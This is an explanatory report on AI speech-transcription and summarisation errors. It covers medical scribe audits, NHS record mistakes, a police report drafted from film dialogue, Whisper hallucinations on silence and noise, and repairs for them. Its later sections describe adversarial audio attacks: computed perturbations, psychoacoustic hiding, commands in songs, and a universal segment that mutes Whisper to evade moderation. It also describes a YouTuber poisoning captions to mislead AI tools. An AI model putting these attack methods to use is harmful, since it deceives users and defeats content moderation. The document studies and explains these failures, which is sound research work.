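The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examines how the province approved 20 suppliers of AI tools that write notes from medical consultations. The province's procurement agency had tested every supplier's tool on the same two simulated consultations and asked medical professionals to judge the notes. Twelve of the 20 tools recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine invented information, such as a referral for therapy or a finding of "no masses", and 17 missed important details about the patient's mental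 health in at least one of the two tests. Note accuracy counted for only 4% of a supplier's score, with no minimum required, while a presence in Ontario counted for 30%.

The evaluators judged only the notes, so their findings don't separate transcription errors from summarising errors. A recogniser could have misheard the drug's name, or the language model could have replaced a correct name. An invented referral seems more likely to have come from the language model, but Koenecke and colleagues showed that a recogniser can invent whole sentences too.

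Will Falk, a consultant who has written about AI in Canadian healthcare, told Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that the audit describes tools from 2024, not current use. This is a fair reason not to treat 12 out of 20 as today's error rate. He also argued that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes. Ontario's guidelines did tell doctors to do so, but the auditor found that the software didn't require them to confirm that they had. The test may also have made the tools look more accurate than they were, because suppliers generated the notes unobserved and could have processed the recordings several times and submitted the best result, although they had to declare that the notes were unedited.

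In England, AI scribe errors have reached patients' records. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) draws on a poll of 4,039 adults and 44 stories from members of the public. The patient watchdog heard from several people who had spotted errors that their clinician had missed. One was a healthcare professional who found a misdiagnosis in the summary of their own appointment. Another patient, who has a communication disability, said the notes didn't reflect what they had meant to say.

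The stories are good evidence that errors get past clinicians and that patients suffer from them. Neither the stories nor the poll can show how often this happens, because people with a complaint have more reason to write in, and the poll was about attitudes, not errors in records. Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer mistakes than clinicians who write their own notes.

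In August 2026, Healthwatch England warned about wrong drug names and diagnoses. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reports that one patient's record listed demyelination, a form of nerve damage associated with multiple sclerosis, when the test result was "null demyelination". Losing "null" reversed the meaning, as losing "not" did in the sentence about the bridge. The word could have disappeared during transcription or summarising, and the published accounts don't make clear which. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* mentions other cases where scribes confused drugs with similar names or left out instructions for repeat prescriptions. Confusing similar names suggests mishearing, though a language model can also confuse names that look alike in writing.

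*La transcription automatique en ses limites* (Guillaud, 2026) cites Charlotte Blease, a researcher at Uppsala University, who considers transcription errors more likely when several people take part in a medical consultation, or when the patient has a complex medical history or speaks limited English. Videos also often have several speakers.

A mock consultation from a preprint by Sebastian Fox and colleagues gives a clearer example of a summarising error. According to SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026), a clinician suggests a thumb splint, then decides on a wrist brace, but the scribe's note records the splint as applied. Better transcription would not have prevented this error unless the recogniser had missed the correction. Even a perfect transcript would contain both suggestions, and the language model would still have to work out that the second replaced the first. People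 in unscripted videos also change their minds, so video summaries can contain the same kind of error.

### Films that enter police reports

Several police departments in the United States have tried software that drafts reports from body-camera footage, and one draft in Utah described an officer turning into a frog. In FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*, a sergeant in Heber City explains that the software had picked up Disney's *The Princess and the Frog*, which was playing in the background. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) spread the story more widely but relied on FOX 13, so it is not independent confirmation.

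The local newspaper, The Park Record, gives a different version in *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025). It reports that Heber City's police chief told the city council the story in late October 2025, before his department began its trial. He had heard it from his son-in-law, an officer in West Jordan, another Utah city. In this version the film was *Harry Potter*, and the report also mentioned a magic book that granted wishes. There could have been two incidents, but both versions include a frog, which suggests a single story that changed in the retelling. The original draft might settle the question, but Draft One, one of the two products that Heber City tested, doesn't keep its drafts, and FOX 13 doesn't identify the software that wrote the report.

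In both versions, the error came from film dialogue. If that is right, the film accidentally added speech to the recording, and the system treated the actors' words as an account of what happened to the officer. Video might help a system detect the television. Code Four, the other product in the trial, uses both video and audio, while Draft One uses only audio.

A report that says an officer turned into a frog is obviously wrong, but a line from a crime drama, such as a threat or a mention of a gun, could fit the incident well enough to stay in the report. Heber City's chief expects supervisors and records staff to catch faulty reports. They weren't at the scene, though, and unless they watch the footage they can judge only whether the text is complete and plausible, so the officer who was there is the most important check. David Ferguson, who heads Utah's association of criminal defence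 lawyers, doubts that every officer will read the drafts carefully. He also worries that an officer who does read one may come to remember its errors as fact and later repeat them in court.

Draft One has an optional setting that encourages careful reading by inserting obvious errors into each draft, which the officer must correct before continuing. The sheriff's office in neighbouring Summit County considered the setting essential but found that it used up much of the time the software was supposed to save. After a 90-day trial with six deputies, the office decided not to buy the product. Heber City had the setting turned off, and its chief hadn't known it existed.

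### Captions altered on purpose

In 2025, the YouTuber f4mi showed how she had altered her captions to stop other channels from using AI to copy her videos. According to PC Gamer's *One YouTuber has been poisoning AI tools that access her videos*, such tools can take a video's content from its subtitle file and combine it with material from other videos. F4mi put misleading text into that file while trying to keep the captions readable for viewers. PC Gamer's article is about tools that copy videos, but such a file could also mislead an assistant that relies on captions, such as Gemini Notebook.

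F4mi's captions are the only deliberate manipulation among these cases, and she changed text, not sound. None of the others is a confirmed malicious audio attack on a deployed video system. Such an attack could be hard to recognise from the transcript alone, because a false sentence planted in a soundtrack can look the same as one picked up from a television in the next room.

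## Laboratory tests with silence, music and noise

If nobody speaks in a recording, its correct transcript is empty, and any word a speech recogniser writes is invented. Researchers can therefore use silence, music and noise to study invented text without establishing what a speaker said. Most have used Whisper. Their experiments explain why it invents text more clearly than the audits of real transcripts do, but they are less useful for estimating how often it does so in ordinary videos.

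### Why Whisper writes when nobody speaks

Whisper's decoder normally uses the sound to choose between plausible words. When there is no speech, Zolkepli explains, it falls back on patterns learned in training and writes fluent text. To write nothing, it has to give the end-of-transcript marker a higher probability than any word, and it often fails to do so.

In *AURA*, Shankar, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe what may go wrong inside the model. The decoder uses a mechanism called cross-attention to weigh different moments of the recording as it writes. In an accurate transcription, the weight moves forward through the recording roughly in step with the words. When the sound offers little evidence, the weight may spread over the whole window, stick to one instant or jump around, and the decoder then relies more on the language patterns it learned in training. The three example recordings,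 all of children, fit this explanation but are too few to establish it.

A different kind of recogniser produces text from noise much less often. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) tested Whisper large-v3 and NVIDIA's Conformer-CTC on 8,732 short city sounds, such as drilling and sirens. Whisper wrote something for 99.97% of them and Conformer-CTC for 13.52%. Conformer-CTC labels each short stretch of sound with either a piece of text or a blank, so it routinely writes nothing. The two models also had different training data, so the decoder may not account for the whole difference.

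Whisper's earlier output can also make it repeat itself. Once it has written a phrase several times, another repetition fits the text so far, and noise provides little evidence against it. For one recording of a barking dog, Whisper wrote "dog, dog, dog, dog". Zolkepli tested this tendency with 1,440 clips that repeat a sound or phrase a known number of times. In 95% of cases, large-v3 wrote no more repetitions than the clip contained. Turbo, a faster version with a much smaller decoder, wrote at least 18 times as many as the clip contained in its worst 5% of cases.

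### What Whisper writes, and where it may come from

Word error rate is undefined for a clip without speech, so researchers count the clips that produce text instead:

invention rate = clips with a non-empty transcript / all speech-free clips

The largest of these tests, reported in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025), used 301,317 recordings. Most came from AudioSet, a collection of ten-second YouTube clips, and the rest were other everyday sounds, artificial hiss and pure silence. The researchers removed anything whose labels suggested speech or singing. They also removed all music, because the labels didn't reliably separate instrumental pieces from songs. Whisper large-v3 produced words or numbers for 40.3% of the recordings.

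The type of sound made only a modest difference. In a separate test on 8,272 AudioSet clips, the share for which Whisper produced text ranged from 31% for background sounds to 49% for sounds with no clear source. Duration seemed to matter more. When the researchers cut or joined 200 recordings to fixed lengths, Whisper produced text for 52.1% of the one-second versions, 11.6% at ten seconds, 27.4% at twenty and 62.3% at thirty. But it produced text for about 41% of the AudioSet clips, which are also ten seconds long. The more dependable finding is that the same sound usually produces different text when it is cut to a different length.

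Whisper often invents the same few phrases. "Thank you" made up 24.8% of the invented outputs and "thanks for watching" another 10.3%, and the ten most common accounted for just over half. Less common ones include "hello everyone welcome to my channel", a transcriber's name, and "subtitles by the amara org community", a credit to a platform where volunteers subtitle videos. A few were obscene threats.

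Barański and colleagues attribute these phrases largely to video transcripts in Whisper's training data. The inference is strong for the credits, because people rarely read subtitle credits aloud and a model could hardly produce the platform's name without having seen it. It is much weaker for "thank you" and "so", which appear in almost any collection of speech. The presence of these transcripts in the training data also doesn't alone explain why silence triggers the phrases. Subtitle files often show credits over closing music or silence, so Whisper may have learned to connect the two. Testing this would require retraining the model without such files, which none of these studies did.

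### Different counts for the same model

Published invention rates for the same model vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. On the city sounds, Wang and colleagues counted any output as an invention and got 99.97% for large-v3. Shankar and colleagues got 98.00% with the same rule, but 89.18% after standardising the text, which removes transcripts containing only punctuation. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, got 76.08% with Whisper's built-in check for missing speech switched on.

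Zolkepli's September 2026 test ran five versions of Whisper on 1,810 clips without speech. Three versions came from OpenAI, and the company Mesolitica had retrained the other two, mainly for Malay. The table shows the share of clips for which each version produced words.

| Version | Room tone (42 clips) | Music (600 clips) | Other sounds (1,168 clips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-v2 | 85.7% | 98.7% | 98.8% |
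| Large-v3 | 61.9% | 97.0% | 89.9% |
| Turbo | 59.5% | 96.7% | 80.7% |
| Malay large-v2 | 35.7% | 69.7% | 76.0% |
| Malay turbo | 16.7% | 31.0% | 9.3% |

If a lone full stop counts as output, all three OpenAI versions failed on every clip. Large-v3 and turbo differ by a single clip on room tone, so the test can't rank them there. Some of the music may contain singing, so a few of the transcribed words could be real lyrics. The other sounds are a more reliable test because people had checked that they contained no voices.

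Mesolitica's training data included recordings without speech, which probably explains why its versions wrote so much less. Malay turbo would rank first in a test that used only silence and noise, but it also missed a lot of real speech. It recovered 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for large-v3, and wrote nothing for 58% of the clips with repeated speech.

### Noise and silence next to real speech

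A video soundtrack usually alternates between speech and other sounds. To imitate this, Barański and colleagues took 80 short spoken recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added noise before the speech, after it or on both sides. In some versions the noise also continued under the voice. They counted a transcript as faulty if it contained a loop or a phrase from their list of commonly invented ones, so they would have missed an unusual invented sentence.

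With one second of added noise, 0.3% of the transcripts were faulty. The share rose to 11.9% with ten seconds, 27.8% with twenty and 44.5% with thirty. Letting the noise overlap with the speech made little difference. Silence caused faults almost as often as noise, in 17.1% of transcripts across all lengths compared with 21.1% for noise. The rate climbed noticeably once a recording exceeded 30 seconds and Whisper needed a second window. The researchers had fixed a setting that Whisper normally varies to retry a repetitive passage, so the default version might produce fewer loops.

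These results suggest that Whisper can invent text in the gaps of a recording even when there is speech elsewhere. With silence, nobody controls which of its habitual phrases Whisper produces, whereas an attacker can compute a sound designed to produce a particular sentence.

Many accuracy benchmarks leave out audio without speech. Zolkepli searched several collections for clips on which large-v3 looped or wrote words where a speech filter found no speech. Such clips made up 54.7% of those searched in AudioSet but only 0.41% in GigaSpeech, although both contain YouTube audio. GigaSpeech's makers had cut its recordings down to the parts with speech, while AudioSet's clips also include the parts without it.

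Shankar and colleagues found a similar effect in TED talks. Standard scoring skips segments with an empty reference transcript, which make up 21% of the test set they used. Large-v3's word error rate was 3.8% on the segments with transcribed speech and 12.4% when the empty segments were included. Most of the errors therefore came from text written where the reference was blank, though some of those segments could contain speech that nobody had transcribed.

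### Repairs and their costs

The simplest fix is to run a voice activity detection filter before Whisper. Barański and colleagues tested two such filters on speech surrounded by noise. Without a filter, Whisper's word error rate was 104.8%, because it added so many words. The older filter, WebRTC, reduced this to 68.3%, and the newer one, Silero, reduced it to 8.0%. When the noise overlapped with the speech, Silero reduced the rate from 112.0% to 10.8%.

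A filter can still mistake noise for speech. Wang and colleagues report that Silero correctly classified only 61% of the clips in ESC-50, a collection of environmental sounds. This is consistent with the large improvement in the other test, because Whisper may write nothing for the noise that gets through. But Silero's errors mean that it can't guarantee an empty transcript.

Another option is to delete known hallucinations from the finished transcript. When Barański and colleagues removed loops and listed phrases, the word error rate fell from 104.8% to 17.1%, and to 6.5% when they also used Silero. Their list omits common expressions such as "thank you" to avoid deleting genuine speech, but this leaves the most frequent hallucination in the transcript. Deleting rarer phrases can also remove genuine speech, since many YouTubers end with "thanks for watching".

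Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala found that phrase filtering barely helped, but they built their list from only 1,200 clips, so this was a weak test of the method. Zolkepli used a much larger list of 40,891 phrases, and 53.6% of large-v3's outputs on voice-free clips matched an entry exactly. The list would catch about half of these outputs if another tool had already established that nobody was speaking.

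Wang and colleagues tried to fix the model itself. Each layer of the decoder has 20 attention heads, small components that weigh the text written so far when the model predicts the next word piece. They switched off heads in the same position in every layer and found three positions that together accounted for over 75% of the inventions. Switching off all three also made Whisper worse at transcribing speech, so they instead retrained those heads on 105 hours of noise and music paired with empty transcripts. The resulting model, Calm-Whisper, invented text for over 80% fewer clips and lost less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy on audiobooks. When they retrained the whole decoder the same way, it wrote almost nothing for noise, but its word error rate on speech rose to 100%.

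Hallucination space projection leaves the model's parameters unchanged. At each step, the decoder represents its current state as a long list of numbers, h. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala compared these lists for noise clips that produced text and noise clips that correctly produced none, and looked for the directions in which the two groups differed most. During transcription, the method removes the part of h that lies along those directions. For a single direction b, scaled to length one, the calculation is:

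h′ = h − α(h · b)b

The product h · b measures how far h points in that direction, and α sets how much of that component to remove. The change raises Whisper's estimated probability that a clip contains no speech, so its built-in check rejects more clips. An "always-on" version applies the change to every recording, while a "gated" version applies it only when Whisper already assigns some probability to the clip having no speech.

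The next table compares the repairs for large-v3. The first four rows are averages over three collections of sounds, and the rest use only the city sounds. The right-hand column gives the word error rate on clean audiobook recordings.

| Repair | Source | Clips with invented text | Word error rate on speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech filter in the program WhisperX | Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | 47.2% → 5.2% | 4.06% → 2.67% |
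| Short phrase list | Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | 47.2% → 44.1% | not reported |
| Gated projection | Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | 47.2% → 4.1% | 4.06% → 6.17% |
| Always-on projection | Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | 47.2% → 0.9% | 4.06% → 12.95% |
| Calm-Whisper | Wang and colleagues | 99.97% → 15.5% | 2.12% → 2.19% |
| Repeat of the Calm-Whisper method | Shankar and colleagues | 89.2% → 2.1% | 1.91% → 2.10% |
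| AURA, which adjusts cross-attention | Shankar and colleagues | 89.2% → 1.9% | 1.91% → 2.29% |

The speech filter looks like the best first choice. It removed nearly as many inventions as gated projection and rejected none of the audiobook clips, whereas gated projection rejected 2.86% and always-on projection 10.5%. WhisperX also divides recordings differently from ordinary Whisper, so the filter may not account for all of the drop in word error rate. The starting average of 47.2% is slightly doubtful because the paper reports the same rate for Whisper small and large-v3 on one collection, which may be a copying error.

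Retraining reduced accuracy only slightly on audiobooks, but those are an easy test. A narrator reading into a good microphone is easier to distinguish from noise than a character whispering over a film score. The phrases missing from Malay turbo's transcripts show how much speech a model can miss when it outputs less text for noise.

Zolkepli tried to avoid that loss by teaching the model both when to write a phrase and when not to. He retrained large-v3 on noise with empty transcripts, then compared the result with versions also trained on synthetic voices saying commonly invented phrases such as "thank you for watching". In 33 pairs of otherwise identical models, adding the spoken phrases reduced inventions in 31 pairs and improved the recovery of real phrases in 32. The best model wrote words for one of the 42 room-tone clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. It still wrote words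 for 47.8% of a harder set of voice-free clips, many of which Zolkepli had chosen because large-v3 failed on them. Its average character error rate across 58 languages also rose from 30.5% to 39.8%, so the retraining could make Whisper worse for many users who speak languages other than English.

### Thirty seconds of film music

In a hypothetical film scene, a woman asks, "Did you lock the door?" Thirty seconds of music follow before a man answers, "I thought you did."

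Without a speech filter, Whisper processes almost a full window of music. It may correctly leave the gap empty, or it may insert "Thank you" between the two lines. If a user then asks an AI system whether the door is locked, the language model could interpret the "Thank you" as a reply to a reassuring answer. Whisper can also use the invented words as context for the next window, which makes a repetition more likely. The closest experiment added thirty seconds of noise and produced faulty transcripts 44.5% of the time. It used no music and never put the noise between two lines, so that figure isn't the probability of an error in this scene.

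With a speech filter, Whisper ideally receives only the two spoken lines and has no gap to fill. But if the music includes singing, the filter may let it through, and Whisper may add the lyrics to the dialogue. If the man mutters his answer under the music, the filter may remove it, and the transcript then ends with an unanswered question. Even when the filter works, the software has to restore the original timestamps after cutting the gap, or the answer will seem to come immediately. That would make a description of the long, tense pause wrong, though it may not affect a plot summary.

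### Newer recognisers and audio-native models

None of these experiments includes the recognisers that now lead the accuracy rankings, such as Fun-Realtime-ASR-preview and Scribe v3. Their low error rates on speech don't show what they output during a musical interlude. NVIDIA trained Canary-1B-v2 partly on recordings without speech to reduce invented text, but Zolkepli didn't test that model.

Audio-native models can invent speech too. *HalluAudio* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven of them on noise with no intelligible speech, asking "What does the speaker say in the recording?" In one published example, GPT-4o-Audio quoted a statement about rising tuition costs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered that a woman had asked about a movie. Two open models produced "Thank you for watching!" and "and subscribe for more videos!", so Whisper is not the only model that produces phrases from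 online video. These models may have learned the phrases directly from videos or from Whisper transcripts.

GPT-4o-Audio answered only 6.0% of the 192 noise questions correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.1%. Some models refuse to answer or claim that they can't access the recording, so not all of the remaining answers were inventions. Gemini did this often, even when the question had a clear answer. Llama-Omni2, an open model, scored 99.9%, but its published reply was that it had no access to the recording, so its score may reflect refusals more than an ability to recognise noise. The question implies that somebody is speaking, which may encourage a model to supply a quotation. A user who asks what a character says during a silent scene makes the same false assumption.

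## Computed attacks on speech recognisers

An attacker who has a recogniser's parameters can calculate a faint sound to add to a recording so that the model transcribes it as a chosen sentence. In 2018, researchers did this with nearly any recording and any sentence, on recognisers that are now obsolete. Later work has extended the attacks to Whisper, but in most experiments the altered sound goes straight into a model that the attacker knows in full. Uploaded videos are harder to attack because the platform re-encodes the sound and may not reveal which recogniser it uses.

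### The optimisation problem

Let x be the samples of a recording and f(x) the recogniser's transcript of it. The attacker chooses a text t and looks for a small perturbation d, another list of samples, such that f(x + d) = t. In the press-conference clip, t might be "The minister said the bridge was safe yesterday." The attacker can turn this aim into a quantity to minimise:

minimise over d: loss(x + d, t) + λ × size(d)

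loss(x + d, t) = −log P(t | x + d)

The loss is small when the recogniser gives the chosen text a high probability. The second term penalises a loud perturbation, and λ sets how much that penalty matters compared with getting the text right. Developers train a recogniser with the same kind of loss by adjusting the model's parameters, whereas the attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the recording. Most attacks are white-box because an attacker who has the parameters can work out whether raising or lowering each sample would make the chosen text more probable.

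An attack that aims at a particular text is targeted. An untargeted attack only has to make the transcript wrong, so it raises the loss for the correct text y, within a limit ε on the size of the perturbation:

maximise over d: loss(x + d, y), with size(d) ≤ ε

An untargeted attack can make a transcript useless, but the attacker can't rely on it to remove "not" and leave the rest of the sentence intact. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, consider untargeted attacks uninteresting because a misspelling such as "sentense" would count as a success.

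A small perturbation can work because a second of audio contains 16,000 samples, and many tiny changes that push the output towards the same text can add up to a large effect. Random changes mostly cancel out. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) compared white noise with a computed signal on wav2vec 2.0, with the added sound at a hundredth of the speech's power. White noise changed the word error rate by no more than 0.2 points, while the computed signal raised it from about 2% to as much as 35.6%.

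### Any sentence, on DeepSpeech

Carlini and Wagner attacked DeepSpeech, an open speech recogniser from Mozilla. They picked ten wrong sentences for each of 100 short recordings and made DeepSpeech write the chosen sentence in every case. They counted only transcripts that matched the chosen sentence letter for letter.

They measured the perturbation by comparing its peak with the recording's peak:

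distortion in dB = 20 × log₁₀(largest value in d / largest value in x)

On average, the perturbation's peak amplitude was 31 dB below the recording's, or about 3% of it (10^(−31/20) ≈ 0.03). Carlini and Wagner compare this to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. In 95% of cases, the perturbation's relative level was between −45 dB (0.6% of the recording's peak) and −15 dB (18%).

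Some targets needed a louder perturbation than others. Each extra letter in the chosen text added roughly 0.1 dB. Making DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as speech took −20 dB on average, and making it output 50 letters per second of audio, its maximum, took −18 dB. Silence was the easiest target. Carlini and Wagner could remove any phrase from the transcript with a perturbation more than 45 dB below the original. They think this partly explains why long recordings are easier to attack than short ones, because the attacker can suppress the sounds that don't fit and keep those that nearly do. Deleting one word, like the "not" in the bridge sentence, may therefore be easier than writing a new sentence, although they didn't test this.

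### Hiding the signal under louder sounds

Limiting only the peak level of a perturbation is a poor way to make it inaudible. According to *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019), this spreads the added sound fairly evenly over the recording. The pauses between words then contain little other sound to cover it.

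Attacks can exploit the limits of human hearing to hide the sounds they add. A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby pitches inaudible, an effect called frequency masking. It can also hide sounds that come just before or after it, which is called temporal masking. *Disappeared Command* (2022) reports that earlier attacks used both. A masked sound can still be present in the data a recogniser processes, so it can affect the transcript without a listener noticing it.

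Qin and colleagues replaced the penalty on size with one based on frequency masking. For each moment and each frequency, they calculated the level below which the original recording would hide an added sound. The penalty is the average excess over that threshold:

penalty = average of max(level of d − masking threshold of x, 0)

The calculation does not penalise a perturbation below the threshold, however strong it is in absolute terms, so the perturbation's energy shifts from the pauses to the loud vowels.

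They tested this on Lingvo, a Google system, using 1,000 audiobook recordings and target sentences of similar length to the originals. Lingvo output the exact target sentence in all 1,000 cases, but transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings perfectly. Listeners with headphones reported noise in 19% of the clean clips, 23% of the masked ones and 66% of clips altered by Carlini and Wagner's method. When comparing a masked clip with its original, they chose the original as more natural 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The perturbation was therefore slightly audible to people who could compare the two, but viewers of an uploaded video usually don't have the original.

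A year earlier, in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) took their hearing thresholds from MP3 compression, which uses them to decide which parts of a sound to discard. They attacked Kaldi, an open toolkit that also had commercial users. Keeping the perturbation strictly below the thresholds made the attack much harder. With the standard computing time, transcripts of the altered speech had a word error rate of over 100% when scored against the attackers' chosen text. With far more computing, at least 91 of 100 attempts succeeded under the strict limit, and 98 of 100 succeeded for speech under a looser one.

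In a listening test, 22 people transcribed the spoken words almost equally well with the perturbation (12.61% error rate) and without it (12.59%). Nobody made out the hidden text. A larger group compared the clips directly and usually rated the originals higher. Music concealed the perturbation better than speech did.

### Commands inside songs

In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) hid commands for voice assistants, such as "Echo, open the front door", in pop songs. When they fed over 200 altered songs directly into Kaldi, it recognised every word of the commands. The perturbation had at most 4% of the song's power (a signal-to-noise ratio of 14 to 18.6 dB).

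They then played songs through loudspeakers in a meeting room, recorded them with a phone 1.5 metres away and gave the recordings to Kaldi. Kaldi recognised between 60% and 96% of the command's words, depending on the command and the loudspeaker. This success rate isn't comparable with those for DeepSpeech and Lingvo, which count whole sentences. The perturbation also had to be far louder than before, with roughly 70% of the power of the song (signal-to-noise ratios of 1.3 and 1.7 dB).

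About 65% of listeners noticed something abnormal in these louder versions, and many attributed it to the loudspeaker or a radio. None of the 204 participants identified any word of a command, even after repeated listening. A viewer could therefore notice something wrong with a soundtrack without realising that it contains a hidden sentence.

DeepSpeech, Lingvo and the Kaldi models of that period are obsolete. Kaldi paired a neural network with an older statistical model of how speech sounds follow one another, and current recognisers have mostly dropped that design. Xie and colleagues caution that each generation of recogniser works differently, so a weakness in one may not exist in the next. The success rates from 2018 and 2019 do not apply to any current product. Attackers can still set up the same optimisation problem for any recogniser whose parameters they can get, including Whisper,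 whose parameters are public.

### Making Whisper write nothing

Raphael Olivier and Bhiksha Raj were the first to study Whisper's weakness to these attacks, according to *Muting Whisper* (Raina, Ma and colleagues, 2024). Olivier and Raj added a computed signal to natural speech, which made Whisper transcribe the speech incorrectly.

Raina and colleagues found a universal attack that works much better than the universal perturbations in Shah and colleagues' benchmark, because it has a simpler aim. In a silent room, Whisper often invents text because it fails to produce its end-of-transcript marker. The attack causes the opposite failure: a short burst of sound before the speech makes the marker Whisper's first output, so it writes nothing at all. The attacker looks for one segment s that does this for a whole collection of recordings x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on:

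maximise over s: P(marker first | s, then x₁) × P(marker first | s, then x₂) × …

To make the recogniser output nothing, the attacker has to control only one step of the decoder, whereas a false sentence requires the right choice at every step. Carlini and Wagner found that silence was the easiest target on DeepSpeech, which is consistent with this explanation.

The segment lasts 0.64 seconds. Raina and colleagues computed one for each of eight versions of Whisper and tested it on audiobook recordings not used to compute it. Between 97.8% and 99.7% of the clips produced an empty transcript. A random sound of the same length had no effect. The segments also produced empty transcripts for 93.5% to 99.9% of BBC television recordings and 93.1% to 99.9% of TED talks. The few audiobook clips that still produced some text were mostly longer ones, and their transcripts were missing at least 40% of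 the words.

In all six tests, segments computed for one Whisper model had a 0% success rate on a model of a different size. Raina and colleagues suggest that this is because the marker corresponds to no real sound. A word such as "zoo" sounds the same whichever model transcribes it, but each model happens to associate a different sound with the marker. Computing a segment for several models at once helped only partly. One attempt with four English versions muted two of them, with success rates of 95.1% and 98.3%, and had no effect on the other two.

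The experiments also went no higher than Whisper's medium size, so they don't include the popular large-v3. The same method could be tried on large-v3, since its parameters are public. Among the sizes tested, though, larger versions took more computing to attack and were harder to mute with a shorter segment.

Speech translation was less vulnerable. Whisper can also translate foreign speech into English, and the researchers tested segments computed for transcription on this task. The smallest version still produced no text for over 94% of clips in each of four languages. For the medium version, the rate fell to 50.7% for German, 21.7% for Russian, 15.5% for Korean and 10.5% for French. An attacker who computed a segment specifically for translation might do better. Xie and colleagues also cite work by Raina and Gales that made Whisper translate speech when it should have transcribed it.

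Raina and colleagues worry most about moderation, because a platform that checks transcripts for hate speech would find nothing to flag in a muted video. They also note that speakers could use the same segment to protect private recordings from automatic transcription. An AI system asked about a muted video might tell the user that nobody speaks in it, which a viewer could easily disprove.

The attack is less effective on long videos because there is no obvious way for a single segment to silence the later 30-second windows of the soundtrack. The tests used short clips with the segment at the very beginning. The segment is quieter than typical speech, but it plays before the speech starts, so nothing masks it. The researchers expect it to sound like static but report no listening test.

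*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes Whisper as still highly vulnerable and traces a shift from perturbations for single recordings to universal opening segments. *GhostPrefix* (2026) adds another such attack and explains that opening segments suit attacks on live transcription, where a perturbation that has to cover the whole speech is useless because the attacker would need the speech in advance.

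### Attacking speech as it happens

Xie and colleagues tried to get round that problem by predicting the speech. Their system transcribes the first few seconds of what someone says, uses a language model to predict what comes next, and generates three seconds of perturbation from both the sound and the predicted text. The attack is untargeted, so it could disrupt the captions of a livestream but can't insert a false statement.

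The highest word error rate, 35.6%, is about three times what the researchers got from their reimplementation of the best earlier live attack. However, that rate applies only if the perturbation is ready the instant it is needed, and generating one took 0.6 seconds on average. Under realistic delays, the language model added fairly little. Across the eight settings with a delay of half a second or a full second, the error rate averaged 18.1%, compared with 15.6% for the same generator without any text and 13.1% for one fixed perturbation used on all recordings.

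It's also doubtful that the attack works because its predictions are correct. When Xie and colleagues replaced the predicted text with a transcript of what the speaker actually said next, the attack did worse in every test without a delay, with 23.5% against 35.6% in the best case. They conclude that text helps the generator whether or not it matches the speech.

The perturbations computed for wav2vec 2.0 also worked on HuBERT, a recogniser of similar design, where they raised the error rate to as much as 19%. They had almost no effect on Whisper's small version, whose error rate stayed within about 1.5 points of its normal 4% for every variant the researchers tried. The researchers suggest that Whisper's decoder can use the surrounding words to make up for a few damaged sounds. They played none of the perturbations through a loudspeaker, so they only simulated an attack on live speech.

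Someone uploading an ordinary video does not need to predict anything, because they have the whole recording and as much time as the calculation takes. In 2018, that was about an hour for one DeepSpeech clip.

### What an upload does to a perturbation

A soundtrack may go through an editing program, a platform's compression and a change of sampling rate between the uploader's computer and the recogniser. Lossy compression looks like an obstacle to an attack because MP3, for example, discards sounds that people are unlikely to hear, and a well-hidden perturbation consists of such sounds.

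Several attack papers report how well their perturbations withstood disturbances. In the table, "hardened" means that the researchers computed the perturbation to work under many random variations of a disturbance instead of under perfect conditions. The percentages use each paper's own definition of success.

| Change to the sound | Source | Ordinary perturbation | Hardened perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
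| Random noise | Carlini and Wagner | fails | works, but about 10 dB louder |
| MP3 compression | Carlini and Wagner | no rate reported | works, but about 15 dB louder |
| Sampling rate cut to 70% | Yuan and colleagues | 0% | 8% |
| Simulated room echo | Qin and colleagues | 0% | 50% to 65% |
| Loudspeaker and phone in a real room | Yuan and colleagues | not reported | 60% to 96% |

Ordinary perturbations are fragile, but an attacker who knows how the sound will be altered can often compensate by making the perturbation louder. An extra 15 dB multiplies its amplitude by 5.6. That would raise the DeepSpeech average from −31 dB to −16 dB, putting the perturbation's peak at about 16% of the recording's. Qin and colleagues found a similar trade-off between robustness and audibility in simulated rooms. Their hardened perturbations succeeded 63% to 65% of the time, and listeners reported noise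 in all of them. After masking, the success rate fell to 50%, and listeners still reported noise in 83%.

The MP3 result is only partial evidence about video, because online video mostly uses other formats, such as AAC and Opus, which discard different parts of the sound. In the nearest thing to a direct test, Yuan and colleagues put a hardened five-second sample containing "open the door", repeated four times, into a video for YouTube and played the sound through a loudspeaker. A phone app from the Chinese company iFLYTEK recognised the command from up to half a metre away. The perturbation apparently survived YouTube's processing, the loudspeaker and the air, but this was a single sample in 2018, and YouTube's compression may have changed since.

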